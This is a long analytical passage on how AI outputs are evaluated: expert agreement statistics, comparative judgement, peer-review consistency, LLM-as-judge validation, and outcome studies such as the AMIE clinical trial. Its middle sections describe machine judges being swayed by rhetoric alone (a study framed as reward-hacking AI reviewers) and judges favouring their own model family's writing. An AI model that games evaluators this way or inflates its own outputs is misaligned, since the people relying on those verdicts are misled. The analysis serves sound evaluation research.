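In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an AI system run experiments and write research reports, then asked 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare the reports. Five people judged each of ten pairs, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The formula then gives $p = 0.70$, so a single expert would pick the worse report 30% of the time. A majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other agreement rates.

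| Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 60% | 68% |
| 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 65% | 77% | 92% |
| 80% | 89% | 99% |

When agreement is near 50%, a small change in it implies a large change in accuracy, so estimating accuracy takes a lot of data. Artiles and colleagues had only ten pairs. If all 50 experts had tossed coins, they would still have reached at least 58% agreement about 9% of the time. The 70% accuracy is therefore useful as an illustration, but it isn't a reliable estimate.

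The formula also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and only guess on the other half. Their average accuracy is 70%, but two judges agree on 66% of pairs, so the formula would put their accuracy at 78%. It would also predict that a majority of five judges is right 93% of the time. The true figure is about 75%, because on the pairs where judges guess, a majority of five is no more accurate than one judge.

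The most serious problem is a bias that all the judges share. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time and agree on 58% of pairs. If one answer in 40% of pairs is so much longer that everyone picks it, but it is better only half the time, agreement rises to 75% while accuracy falls to 62%. From that level of agreement, the formula would give an accuracy of 85%. A larger panel would not correct the mistake, because every new judge would make it too.

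Agreement cannot show that judges do better than chance, because judges who are right 30% of the time agree as often as judges who are right 70% of the time. In a role with no answer key, a pair may also have no better answer, and then $p$ has no meaning for that pair.

### Thurstone's law and the marking of school work

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used disagreement to measure how far apart two things are. He assumed that the quality a person perceives in an item varies randomly around a fixed value, and that she prefers whichever item seems better at that moment. In the simplest version of his law, the random variation has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every item, and

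$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the fixed value for item $i$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 84% of judges prefer essay A to essay B, then A is one unit better, taking $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ as the unit. If 69% prefer B to C, then B is half a unit better. A should therefore beat C by one and a half units, or about 93% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one and gives very similar results.

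Low agreement has another possible explanation under Thurstone's law. The experts who compared AI research reports may have been competent, but the two reports in a pair may have been almost equally good. A researcher can tell these explanations apart by adding some pairs with an obvious quality gap. MYCIN's evaluators did something similar when they included a medical student's prescriptions.

Educational researchers adapted Thurstone's method into comparative judgement, a way of marking school work. Examiners compare scripts two at a time, and a statistical model converts their choices into a score for each script. The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability, which is meant to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between scripts rather than noise.

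Across 49 such assessments, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and reaching 0.9 took 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two scripts, so 100 scripts need about 500 to 700 comparisons for 0.7 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.9. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, but that researchers should require a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

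These figures are for scoring individual scripts. Estimating an average win rate over many questions takes far fewer comparisons per answer. In GDPval, three judges assessed each machine deliverable. That number is reasonable for an average over 220 tasks but too small to tell which deliverables were good.

Kinnear and colleagues found that scale separation reliability is a good proxy for agreement between judges. A high value therefore suggests that another group of similar judges would produce much the same ranking. It does not show that the ranking is right, since judges who all reward neat handwriting would also produce a reliable scale.

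### How the choice of pairs can inflate reliability

An examiner learns little from comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one, so some systems use earlier results to pair scripts that seem close in quality. Advocates of this adaptive method reported very high reliability from fewer comparisons. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that much of this reliability can be spurious, because adaptive pairing produced values above 0.8 even from random data.

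To see how this can happen, suppose every script is equally good and judges choose by tossing a coin. After the first round, the system pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. A script that wins again has beaten a "strong" opponent, so the model raises its score further, while a script that loses again gets a still lower score. The two are rarely compared with each other, so few later comparisons can correct the mistake. The scores end up widely spread, as if the scripts really differed in quality.

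In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) found the same inflation with real English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, it was 0.82. A separate study without adaptive pairing reported only 0.70, yet its scores matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one marking company made its system less adaptive because of such concerns, and the largest platform stopped exploring an adaptive system.

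The same paper warns that Swiss tournaments, which pair contestants with similar records, can also greatly increase the bias. Artiles and colleagues used a Swiss-style schedule when a machine judge ranked their AI-written reports. A reliability figure calculated from those choices would probably be too high, and a fixed random schedule would have been safer.

Comparing may also matter less to the method's success than its name suggests. Tom Bramley's editorial *The CJ landscape* (Research Matters, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers converted several examiners' ordinary marks into artificial comparisons and fitted the usual model. The resulting scores were as good as scores from real comparisons at predicting pupils' performance on related assessments. The researchers concluded that the benefit comes from combining many judgements with a statistical model. This weakens the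 case for comparison based on the older finding that people agree more when they rank translations than when they rate them. Bramley also notes that quick, intuitive choices may be biased in much the same way as first impressions of people.

### Two committees reviewing the same papers

The AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent expert committees to measure how far they agree. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%.

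The committees agreed on 77% of papers, but much of that agreement could be chance, because both reject most papers. Two committees that accepted 22.7% of papers at random would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.35. The formula for a two-way choice would put each committee's accuracy at about 87%, which is misleading for the same reason. In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

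The committees agreed least on the best papers. One committee recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. This matters when comparing a machine with the best human performers, because judges may reliably reject weak answers without being able to rank strong ones.

Agreement within a panel was also weak evidence that another panel would agree. For 24 papers in 2021, each committee was unanimous, yet the two committees reached opposite verdicts. The reviewers on each committee had discussed the papers, so their opinions were not independent. A study that lets judges talk before recording their choices will overstate how much they agree.

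*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits each 2014 reviewer's score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. After removing severity, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the remaining variation to quality and half to individual opinion. They call the quality half objective, but in their model, quality includes anything that reviewers share, even a prejudice.

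On these figures, the scores of two individual reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.55 they found between the two committees. But each committee's score was an average over about three reviewers, which should cancel some of the individual opinion and raise the correlation to about 0.75. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on a committee influenced each other.

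Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as correctness. If both committees chose papers by the number of references, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They also found that, over the next seven years, reviewers' scores correlated significantly with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Accepted papers all scored fairly well, which makes a correlation harder to find, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the results suggest that the reviewers were better at recognising poor work than at picking out the best.

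### Checking a machine judge against people

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. To validate the model, they usually set aside one human judge at a time and check whether the model agrees with the majority of the remaining judges about as often as that person does. The study of contracts professors used this method.

A fair comparison must measure human and machine judges against the same target. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), people and machines scored whether answers had met the requirements of a task. One person's scores had an average correlation of 0.474 with another person's. The machines' correlation with one person at a time was slightly lower, at 0.418. Their correlation with the average of three people was 0.519, but this doesn't show that they did better than a human judge, because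 averaging removes some of the people's individual errors and makes the target easier to match.

Results from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on what the machine has to judge.

| Study | What the judges decided | Machine with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, law and finance | Whether an answer meets a written criterion | κ about 0.60 | κ 0.589 |
| GDPval | Which piece of professional work is better | 66% | 71% |
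| Artiles and colleagues | Which AI research report is better | 68% | 58% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether an answer met the task's requirements | r = 0.418 | r = 0.474 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether the language is acceptable | r = 0.207 | r = 0.357 |

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals to write questions in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. On 101 of the tasks, two of the three models they tried as judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the experts had already done most of the judging by choosing the criteria and deciding how much each should count. The models only had to check whether each criterion applied, and the researchers had asked for criteria on which most readers would agree.

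The machine judge of the AI research reports had the harder task of choosing the better report. This judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. These results are far too weak to show that GPT-5.5 was right about 95% of the time, which is what 68% agreement would imply if the experts were right 70% of the time. The interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so it includes the experts' 58%. GPT-5.5 could also agree with the experts often without being accurate, if its choices depended on the same superficial features as theirs. Both reports in each pair came from AI, so the check did not test whether GPT-5.5 judges human work fairly.

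A high match rate can hide a bias that reverses the result. Let $w$ be the share of pairs in which experts prefer the machine's answer. Suppose the machine judge picks the machine's answer in a share $s$ of those pairs, and in a share $f$ of the pairs in which experts prefer the human's. The judge will then report a win rate of

$$r = sw + f(1-w)$$

Suppose a machine judge picks the AI's answer in 95% of the pairs where experts prefer it ($s = 0.95$) and in 40% of the pairs where they prefer the human answer ($f = 0.40$). If the experts' preferences are evenly split, the judge agrees with them on about 78% of pairs, which many researchers would find acceptable. But the same judge would give an AI that experts prefer only 30% of the time a win rate of about 57%. A validation should therefore report $s$ and $f$ separately. A researcher who knows both can solve for $w$, the share of pairs in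 which experts prefer the AI's answer, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers.

### Position, length and family bias

Machine judges often favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual control, used in the Harvard study of peer reviews, is to show each pair in both orders and count a choice only if it is the same both times. But this tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because the pairs it drops are probably the closest ones. If the judge consistently picks A in 60 of 100 pairs and B in 20, and changes its choice in the other 20, A's win rate is 75% without the inconsistent pairs but 70% if they count as ties.

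Machine judges also tend to favour longer answers. The remedies are the same as for human judges, but experiments with padded answers are especially easy with a machine, because it can judge thousands of altered pairs cheaply and retains no memory of the shorter version.

Language models can also recognise and favour their own writing, so careful researchers choose a judge from a different company than the model being judged. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias. They fine-tuned two small models from different families to coach dental hygiene students, then checked whether any of five machine judges gave unusually high scores to the coach from its own family. None met their criterion for bias, though a test with only two coaches could easily miss a small bias.

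Using a judge from a different model family may not prevent self-preference when the other contestant is human. DeShong and colleagues cite research that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to who wrote it. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and write in similar ways, so a judge from one company may find another company's prose more familiar than a person's. The Harvard study, whose judge and reviewer models came from different companies, may have had this problem. A better check is to include pairs of human answers that experts have already ranked, because the judge cannot match those rankings by favouring machines.

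### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

Some researchers use several machine judges and treat their agreement as evidence that their judgments are right. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with 42 machine judges, including fine-tuned versions of the same models, on answers to everyday and health questions in Indian languages. The machines agreed with each other about whether the language was acceptable as much as people did, with correlations of 0.356 and 0.357, but the correlation between machines and people was only 0.207. The machines seem to have shared a standard that differed from the one people used.

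The gap was larger when judges had to pick the better of two answers to a health question. Kappa was 0.445 between machines but 0.128 between machines and people. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had only one combined set of human verdicts for those questions, so they could not measure how well people agreed with each other. If people disagreed a lot, no judge could have matched them well.

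Adding more machine judges did not solve the problem, because their average moved towards the judgement they shared, as in the example of judges who all pick the longer answer. Training the judges on human ratings made them use more of the scoring range but hardly changed which answers they rated higher.

The machines did much better at judging whether an answer met the task's requirements, where their correlation with people was 88% of the human level. Advice and legal judgement have few requirements that a judge can check in this way. Many of the machine judges were older models, and the study covered only Indian languages, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. But the study shows that a researcher cannot tell from agreement among machines whether people would agree with them.

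### Whether rhetoric alone moves a machine's score

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers*, measured how far presentation affects machine judges of research. They had two language models rewrite 120 papers submitted to an AI conference, with instructions to keep the methods, results and meaning. Some rewrites made the claims of novelty more assertive, and others more cautious. Other pairs of rewrites changed the scope of the claims, the emphasis on favourable results, the prominence of the contributions, the formality of technical passages, or the complexity of the language. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites, 4,200 manuscripts in all.

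Emphasising favourable results raised the overall score by up to 0.93 points, depending on the rewriting and reviewing models. Making claims of novelty more cautious lowered it by up to 0.73 points. For comparison, telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points. The two ways of presenting the evidence also changed the chance that a reviewer would at least weakly recommend acceptance by an average of 13 percentage points.

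More sophisticated vocabulary and sentences had almost no effect. The AI reviewers responded mostly to how strongly a paper presented its case, so correcting the grammar or matching the vocabulary of two answers would not remove the bias. Strict instructions lowered scores overall but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

Li and colleagues checked automatically that citations, figures and code had survived the rewriting, but they relied on instructions to preserve the scientific meaning, so some rewrites may have changed more than the rhetoric. The experiment also had no human reviewers, who might be just as easily swayed, and it used scores instead of paired comparisons. A similar test for paired comparisons would pair the same human answer once with a cautious version of the machine's answer and once with a confident version, and count how often the judge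 changed its choice.

If machine judges penalise caution in the same way, they could be unfair to human experts. A lawyer who writes "a court would probably enforce this" may be more accurate than a machine that leaves out "probably". In the study of contracts professors, how confident an answer sounded had no clear effect on the human judges' choices.

### Asking a machine to certify judgement

Machine judges are a particular problem when a study tests whether machines have the judgement that an adviser or reviewer needs. Their ratings are useful only if they can recognise good judgement, and assuming that they can is close to assuming what the study is supposed to test.

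Using a machine to judge a machine's answers is not entirely circular, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. Many people can tell good legal advice from bad without being able to give it. A machine might therefore be a competent judge before it is a competent adviser, and researchers can test its judgement by comparing its choices with those of experts.

But that comparison is only as informative as the experts' own choices. If two experts agree only 58% of the time, matching them is a low standard, and when the machine disagrees with the majority, the choices alone don't show which side is wrong. The check also applies only to answers like those in the sample. A machine judge validated on last year's models may make different mistakes with newer ones, which may write more persuasively or fail in less obvious ways.

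A machine judge may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the AI it judges. In the study that had scientists rate each criticism in a peer review, AI reviewers often made mistakes because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's accepted methods. A machine judge with the same gap would miss those mistakes and might rate a review highly for sounding thorough.

The dental hygiene project used no expert judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with model feedback. The researchers trained small models on up to 3,800 of them and kept the other 200 for testing, and other models scored the results. On six of seven measures, two of the judges that ran on local computers agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. DeShong and colleagues say this does not show that the coaching is correct, because machine judges can agree and share a bias.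 They use machine judges only to narrow the field of candidates, and propose that experts then grade the coaching without seeing the machines' scores. The machine judge would pass if its agreement with the experts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. With few experts, even a poor judge could pass, so this test needs a non-inferiority margin just as the original comparison does.

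## Whether the preferred answer works better in practice

Experts' choices are a weak standard when the experts often disagree. A stronger check is to use the answers and see which ones produce better results. This can show whether the machine's answers still do better on average, and whether the answers that judges liked most worked best. These are separate questions, because judges could be wrong about the machine's average lead and still be good at telling strong answers from weak ones.

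### Rating research ideas before anyone tries them

A team at Stanford tested research ideas both by blind comparison and in practice. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (the part of AI that deals with text) $300 each to write a proposal, with $1,000 bonuses for the best five. The proposals were all about better ways to prompt, or instruct, a language model, and covered seven topics such as reducing bias or improving mathematical reasoning.

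For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 rough ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs. The researchers took 49 of the top-ranked ideas, matched to the topics the experts had chosen. Si also picked 49 by hand from everything the model had produced, and some ideas were in both sets.

A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the machine's proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance. The machine's top-ranked proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the experts' 902. Seventy-nine reviewers then scored proposals from 1 to 10 rather than choosing between pairs.

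The machine's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.62 for novelty, compared with 4.86 for the experts' ideas. The difference was significant even when each idea counted only once. Overall scores were almost equal, at 4.83 for the machine's ideas and 4.69 for the experts'. The hand-picked ideas scored higher overall, at 5.32.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the novelty result. Thirty-seven of the 49 experts thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas, so the AI's ideas were not being compared with the experts' best work. The reviewers also seem to have paid little attention to whether an idea could be carried out. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility.

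### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers were recruited to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine's. They chose topics they knew but were each given a random idea within them, so they could not pick the ones that looked promising. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change experimental details but not the method, and had to write a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and the code.

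| Score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Machine ideas before | Human ideas after | Machine ideas after | Machine's lead before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 | +0.87 → −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 | +1.25 → −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 | +1.17 → −0.66 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 | +0.79 → −0.56 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The safest reading is that the machine's lead disappeared, because the evidence that its ideas ended up worse is weaker. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project are not independent, and none of the final differences is significant when each idea is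 counted once.

Neither group did well. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 4 means a major conference would reject the paper, and an effectiveness score of 5 means its results were mixed compared with existing methods.

Some of the machine's fall may be luck. The 24 machine ideas in the follow-up had scored 5.38 overall beforehand, well above the 4.83 for all 49 of the top-ranked ones. Ideas that score above their group's average have often met generous reviewers, so they tend to drop when new reviewers score them, whatever happens in between. If the averages for the full sets of ideas serve as the starting point instead, the swing against the machine shrinks by about a tenth for novelty and by about half for the overall score. It is still a swing from ahead to behind on every measure. (If some of the 24 came from the hand-picked set, luck explains less.)

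### Why the lead disappeared

One explanation is that the first reviewers gave credit for results they could not check. Several wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded, and scored it on that assumption. The later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing comparisons with other methods, heavy computing requirements and poorly chosen measures, which the first group had mostly overlooked. One of the machine's proposals relied on a dataset that did not exist.

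This explains the fall in effectiveness better than the fall in novelty. A failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original, yet the novelty score fell by a point for the machine's ideas and not at all for the human ones. Perhaps the machine's proposals described familiar methods in unfamiliar terms, which became obvious once someone had coded them.

The selection of the machine's ideas may also have inflated their early scores. The team had Claude rank the ideas because it could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones in 71% of pairs, so it had some skill at predicting what reviewers like. Taking the top few of 200 ideas from this ranking favours ideas that look good on paper, including any that aren't good, whereas each expert submitted only one idea.

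The follow-up may also have favoured the kind of idea humans propose. Each project had three months and a modest budget, and experienced researchers know what fits within those limits. The machine often proposed recruiting experts or native speakers to assess the results, which excited the first reviewers. But the people carrying out six of its ideas replaced this with cheaper automatic scoring, a change that no human idea required, and reviewers then criticised the lack of human assessment. With more money, those six projects might have done better.

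However, leaving them out did not change the conclusions. There is also little sign that people carried out the machine's ideas carelessly. Reviewers scored both groups almost identically for faithfulness to the original proposal and for code quality. The people working on machine ideas spent less time, 94 hours compared with 113, but they also knew their topics slightly better. I think the main reason for the reversal is that reviewers could not test the proposals' promises, and that luck and the selection of ideas make it look larger than it is.

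In the same study, the correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the machine's ideas (interval about −0.5 to 0.3) and 0.16 for the human ones (about −0.3 to 0.6). This suggests that reviewers could not tell which ideas would do well, but the intervals are wide because there were so few ideas. The early scores were also noisy. When the team used half the reviewers to sort ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 66% for the NeurIPS 2021 committees on the same measure. Averaging more than two to four reviews per idea might reveal some ability to predict which ideas do well.

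### Research ideas from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and more recent studies have mostly returned to judging proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six models and found that reviewers rated their proposals 11 points below human research papers overall. This is the opposite of the 2024 result, though published research is a much harder baseline than ideas written for $300. The gap was largest for execution, especially among proposals with no counterpart in the human research. But reviewers were rating how well a proposal seemed to handle execution, so these ratings have the same weakness as the first Stanford reviews.

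*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes a project by Si and others that automatically tested ideas for training language models and used the results to guide the search for better ones. This search beat the baseline methods. However, when the team used the results as a reward for training the model that produced the ideas, its ideas could become much less varied. Automatic trials make outcomes easy enough to obtain that they can replace judges altogether, but only for ideas that a computer can test by itself.

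### AMIE with actors and with patients

In medicine, a good answer depends partly on getting the right information from the patient. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill in AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Actors playing patients consulted both AMIE and a primary care doctor by text, in random order and without knowing which was which. The journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, covers 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

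AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate when checked against each scenario's correct diagnosis, so the judges preferred the system that diagnosed more accurately. But the doctors were not used to consulting by text, and an actor who has learned a case may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient. Later studies extended the simulations to repeated visits (*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*) and to video (*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026)), again with actors.

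*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tried AMIE with real patients at a clinic in Boston. One hundred people who had booked an urgent appointment talked to AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched. Each patient's own doctor received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records.

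Ninety-eight patients completed both steps. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. In a blind comparison, internal medicine doctors found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of plans, but they rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The blinding seems to have worked fairly well, because judges guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, with an interval that includes 50%.

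The eight-week diagnosis is much closer to a real outcome than an actor's rating, but it is not fully independent of AMIE. Tests confirmed it in only 46 cases. In the other 52 it rested on a clinician's opinion, often that of the doctor who had received AMIE's list. If the list influenced that doctor, it may also have influenced the diagnosis used to score AMIE. Among the doctors who said they had read the transcript, 57% thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The blind comparison has the same problem, because the clinic's doctors may have taken ideas from AMIE. They also had the patient's records and could examine the patient, which AMIE could not.

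The researchers had blind ratings of both lists for every patient and, in 46 cases, a diagnosis that a test had confirmed. They could have checked whether the list that judges preferred was more often right, but they measured accuracy only for AMIE's lists.

The study also can't show whether patients ended up healthier, because everyone used AMIE and then saw a doctor. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version published in *The Lancet*, reports one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and five cases that needed clinical clarification. Measuring the effect on care requires a group of patients who don't use the system. In February 2026, Google announced a nationwide randomised trial with Included Health, a telemedicine company, according to the American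 Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026).

### When people have to use the answer themselves

AMIE's patients had a doctor to interpret its suggestions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a medical problem and asked what kind of care it called for, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and health websites.

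When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming relevant conditions.

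The answers got worse in two steps. First, depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the missing details came out later in only seven of those. Second, people failed to use much of what the chatbots told them. A chatbot typically suggested about two conditions. About a third of the suggestions were right, compared with 39% of the conditions that people finally listed, so people chose barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

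The chatbots also made some of the errors. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues did not collect blind preferences, so their trial does not test judges. But it shows that a typical blind comparison leaves out how well people do when they use the chatbot themselves. A judge who read the chatbots' answers to the full descriptions would probably have rated them, correctly, well above a layperson's, yet the person at home would still have been better off with a search engine.

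Simulating the users did not reveal the problem. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and it did well on different scenarios than they did. AMIE's trial with real patients gives some hope for the first step, because AMIE asks questions to fill gaps and its lists were mostly good. The trial did not test the second step, because a doctor made the decisions.

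The conversations date from autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between what the model can answer on its own and what its users get from it. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, so they may have described them less fully than someone in pain would.

### Roles where the outcome comes soon

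The results of tutoring show within days or weeks, and those of a diagnosis often do too, so a researcher can test the judges' choices directly in these roles. A panel picks the answer it prefers from two, and the researcher then randomly gives each student or patient one of them. If the judges prefer more useful answers, people who got the preferred answer will do better. Without random assignment, the comparison may fail because stronger students might seek out the better answers.

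The law professors' study did not measure what students learned, but it would have been well suited to testing whether the preferred answer teaches better. Students could have read either the preferred or the rejected answer and, a week later, solved a new problem that depends on the same rule. The delay matters because a polished explanation may help a student repeat the rule the same afternoon without helping her apply it later.

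Such tests need many pairs. Let $h$ be the share of pairs in which the preferred answer also gives the better result. Judges with no skill have an $h$ of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of telling skilled judges from guessers, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{h(1-h)}}{h - 0.5}\right)^2$$

pairs. If the judges are right 70% of the time, 47 pairs are enough. If they are right 60% of the time, it takes 194. For research ideas at 103 hours each, 194 pairs would mean about 40,000 hours of work, or around twenty working years. For explanations of contract law, a few large classes might do, though the researcher should give each answer to many students so that differences between students cancel out.

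Some outcomes are known quickly, but only for one of the possible decisions. A court judge who releases a defendant soon learns whether he comes back for trial, but a judge who jails him never learns whether he would have. Comparing a machine's bail decisions with a court judge's therefore requires guessing whether defendants would have come back in the cases where the machine would have released them and the court judge did not.

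### Roles where it never comes

Later events can't settle whether a prison sentence was just or whether someone was right to forgive a brother. A researcher can ask people a year after they took the advice whether they regret it, but people get used to their choices, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

The closest substitute for measuring outcomes is to examine the answers more carefully. In the Stanford experiments, reviewers' opinions of the machine's ideas fell after somebody had spent a hundred hours working on them. A researcher could test legal opinions in a similar way by paying a lawyer to spend a day checking every citation and looking for the best counterargument, then showing a new panel both opinions with the lawyer's notes. If the machine wins 70% of comparisons without the notes and 50% with them, much of its lead depended on the first panel not seeing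 what the lawyer found. The lawyer would need to work equally hard on both opinions without knowing who wrote them.

Researchers can also test the evaluators on related questions that do have answers. For example, a panel could compare opinions in cases where the truth is already known, the kind Volokh would use to test a program's assessment of witnesses. If the panel preferred the wrong side's opinion half the time, there would be little reason to trust it to certify an AI court judge. Doing well would be weaker evidence, because someone can be good at spotting a false account of events and poor at deciding what the law should require.

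Moral advice usually includes predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. The man who hid a trust fund from his spouse needs to know how she is likely to react, whether a lawyer should be present and what happens to the money if they divorce. Researchers could ask advisers to state such predictions explicitly, then follow volunteers who face similar decisions. They could also borrow from the chatbot trial by checking whether people understood the advice well enough to act on it. An adviser who misjudges how families react, or whose clients cannot say afterwards what he recommended, is a poor adviser even if nobody can prove his moral view was mistaken.

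## What quality the judges are judging

When no outcome will show which answer was right, the judges' choices are the only evidence, so it matters what the judges are responding to. Researchers ask which answer shows better judgement, or which one a student should read, but few could define the quality they have in mind. Some also hope to find a perspective, meaning the writer's own considered point of view, which is even harder to define.

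### Recognising understanding without defining it

Mathematics teachers have a similar difficulty assessing understanding. They can often tell a student who understands an idea from one who has memorised the steps, but a marking scheme that captures the difference is very hard to write. *Measuring conceptual understanding using comparative judgement* (Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues, 2016) therefore recommends comparative judgement, which needs no marking scheme.

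For each of three topics, students explained an idea in writing to an imaginary reader who was new to it, and PhD students in psychology or mathematics compared the explanations in pairs. The students who wrote the explanations also completed part of an established test on the topic. If the judges were recognising understanding, students whose explanations won more often should also have done better on the test. The table shows the correlations.

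| Topic | Students | Comparative scores and established test | The same, corrected for noise | Comparative scores and course or school results | Established test and course or school results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-values in statistics | 20 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Derivatives in calculus | 40 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Letters in algebra (ages 11–12) | 46 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

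The correction is needed because two noisy measures of the same thing cannot correlate perfectly. It divides the correlation $r$ by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

Bisson and colleagues give the corrected figure only for p-values, and the other two follow from the same formula.

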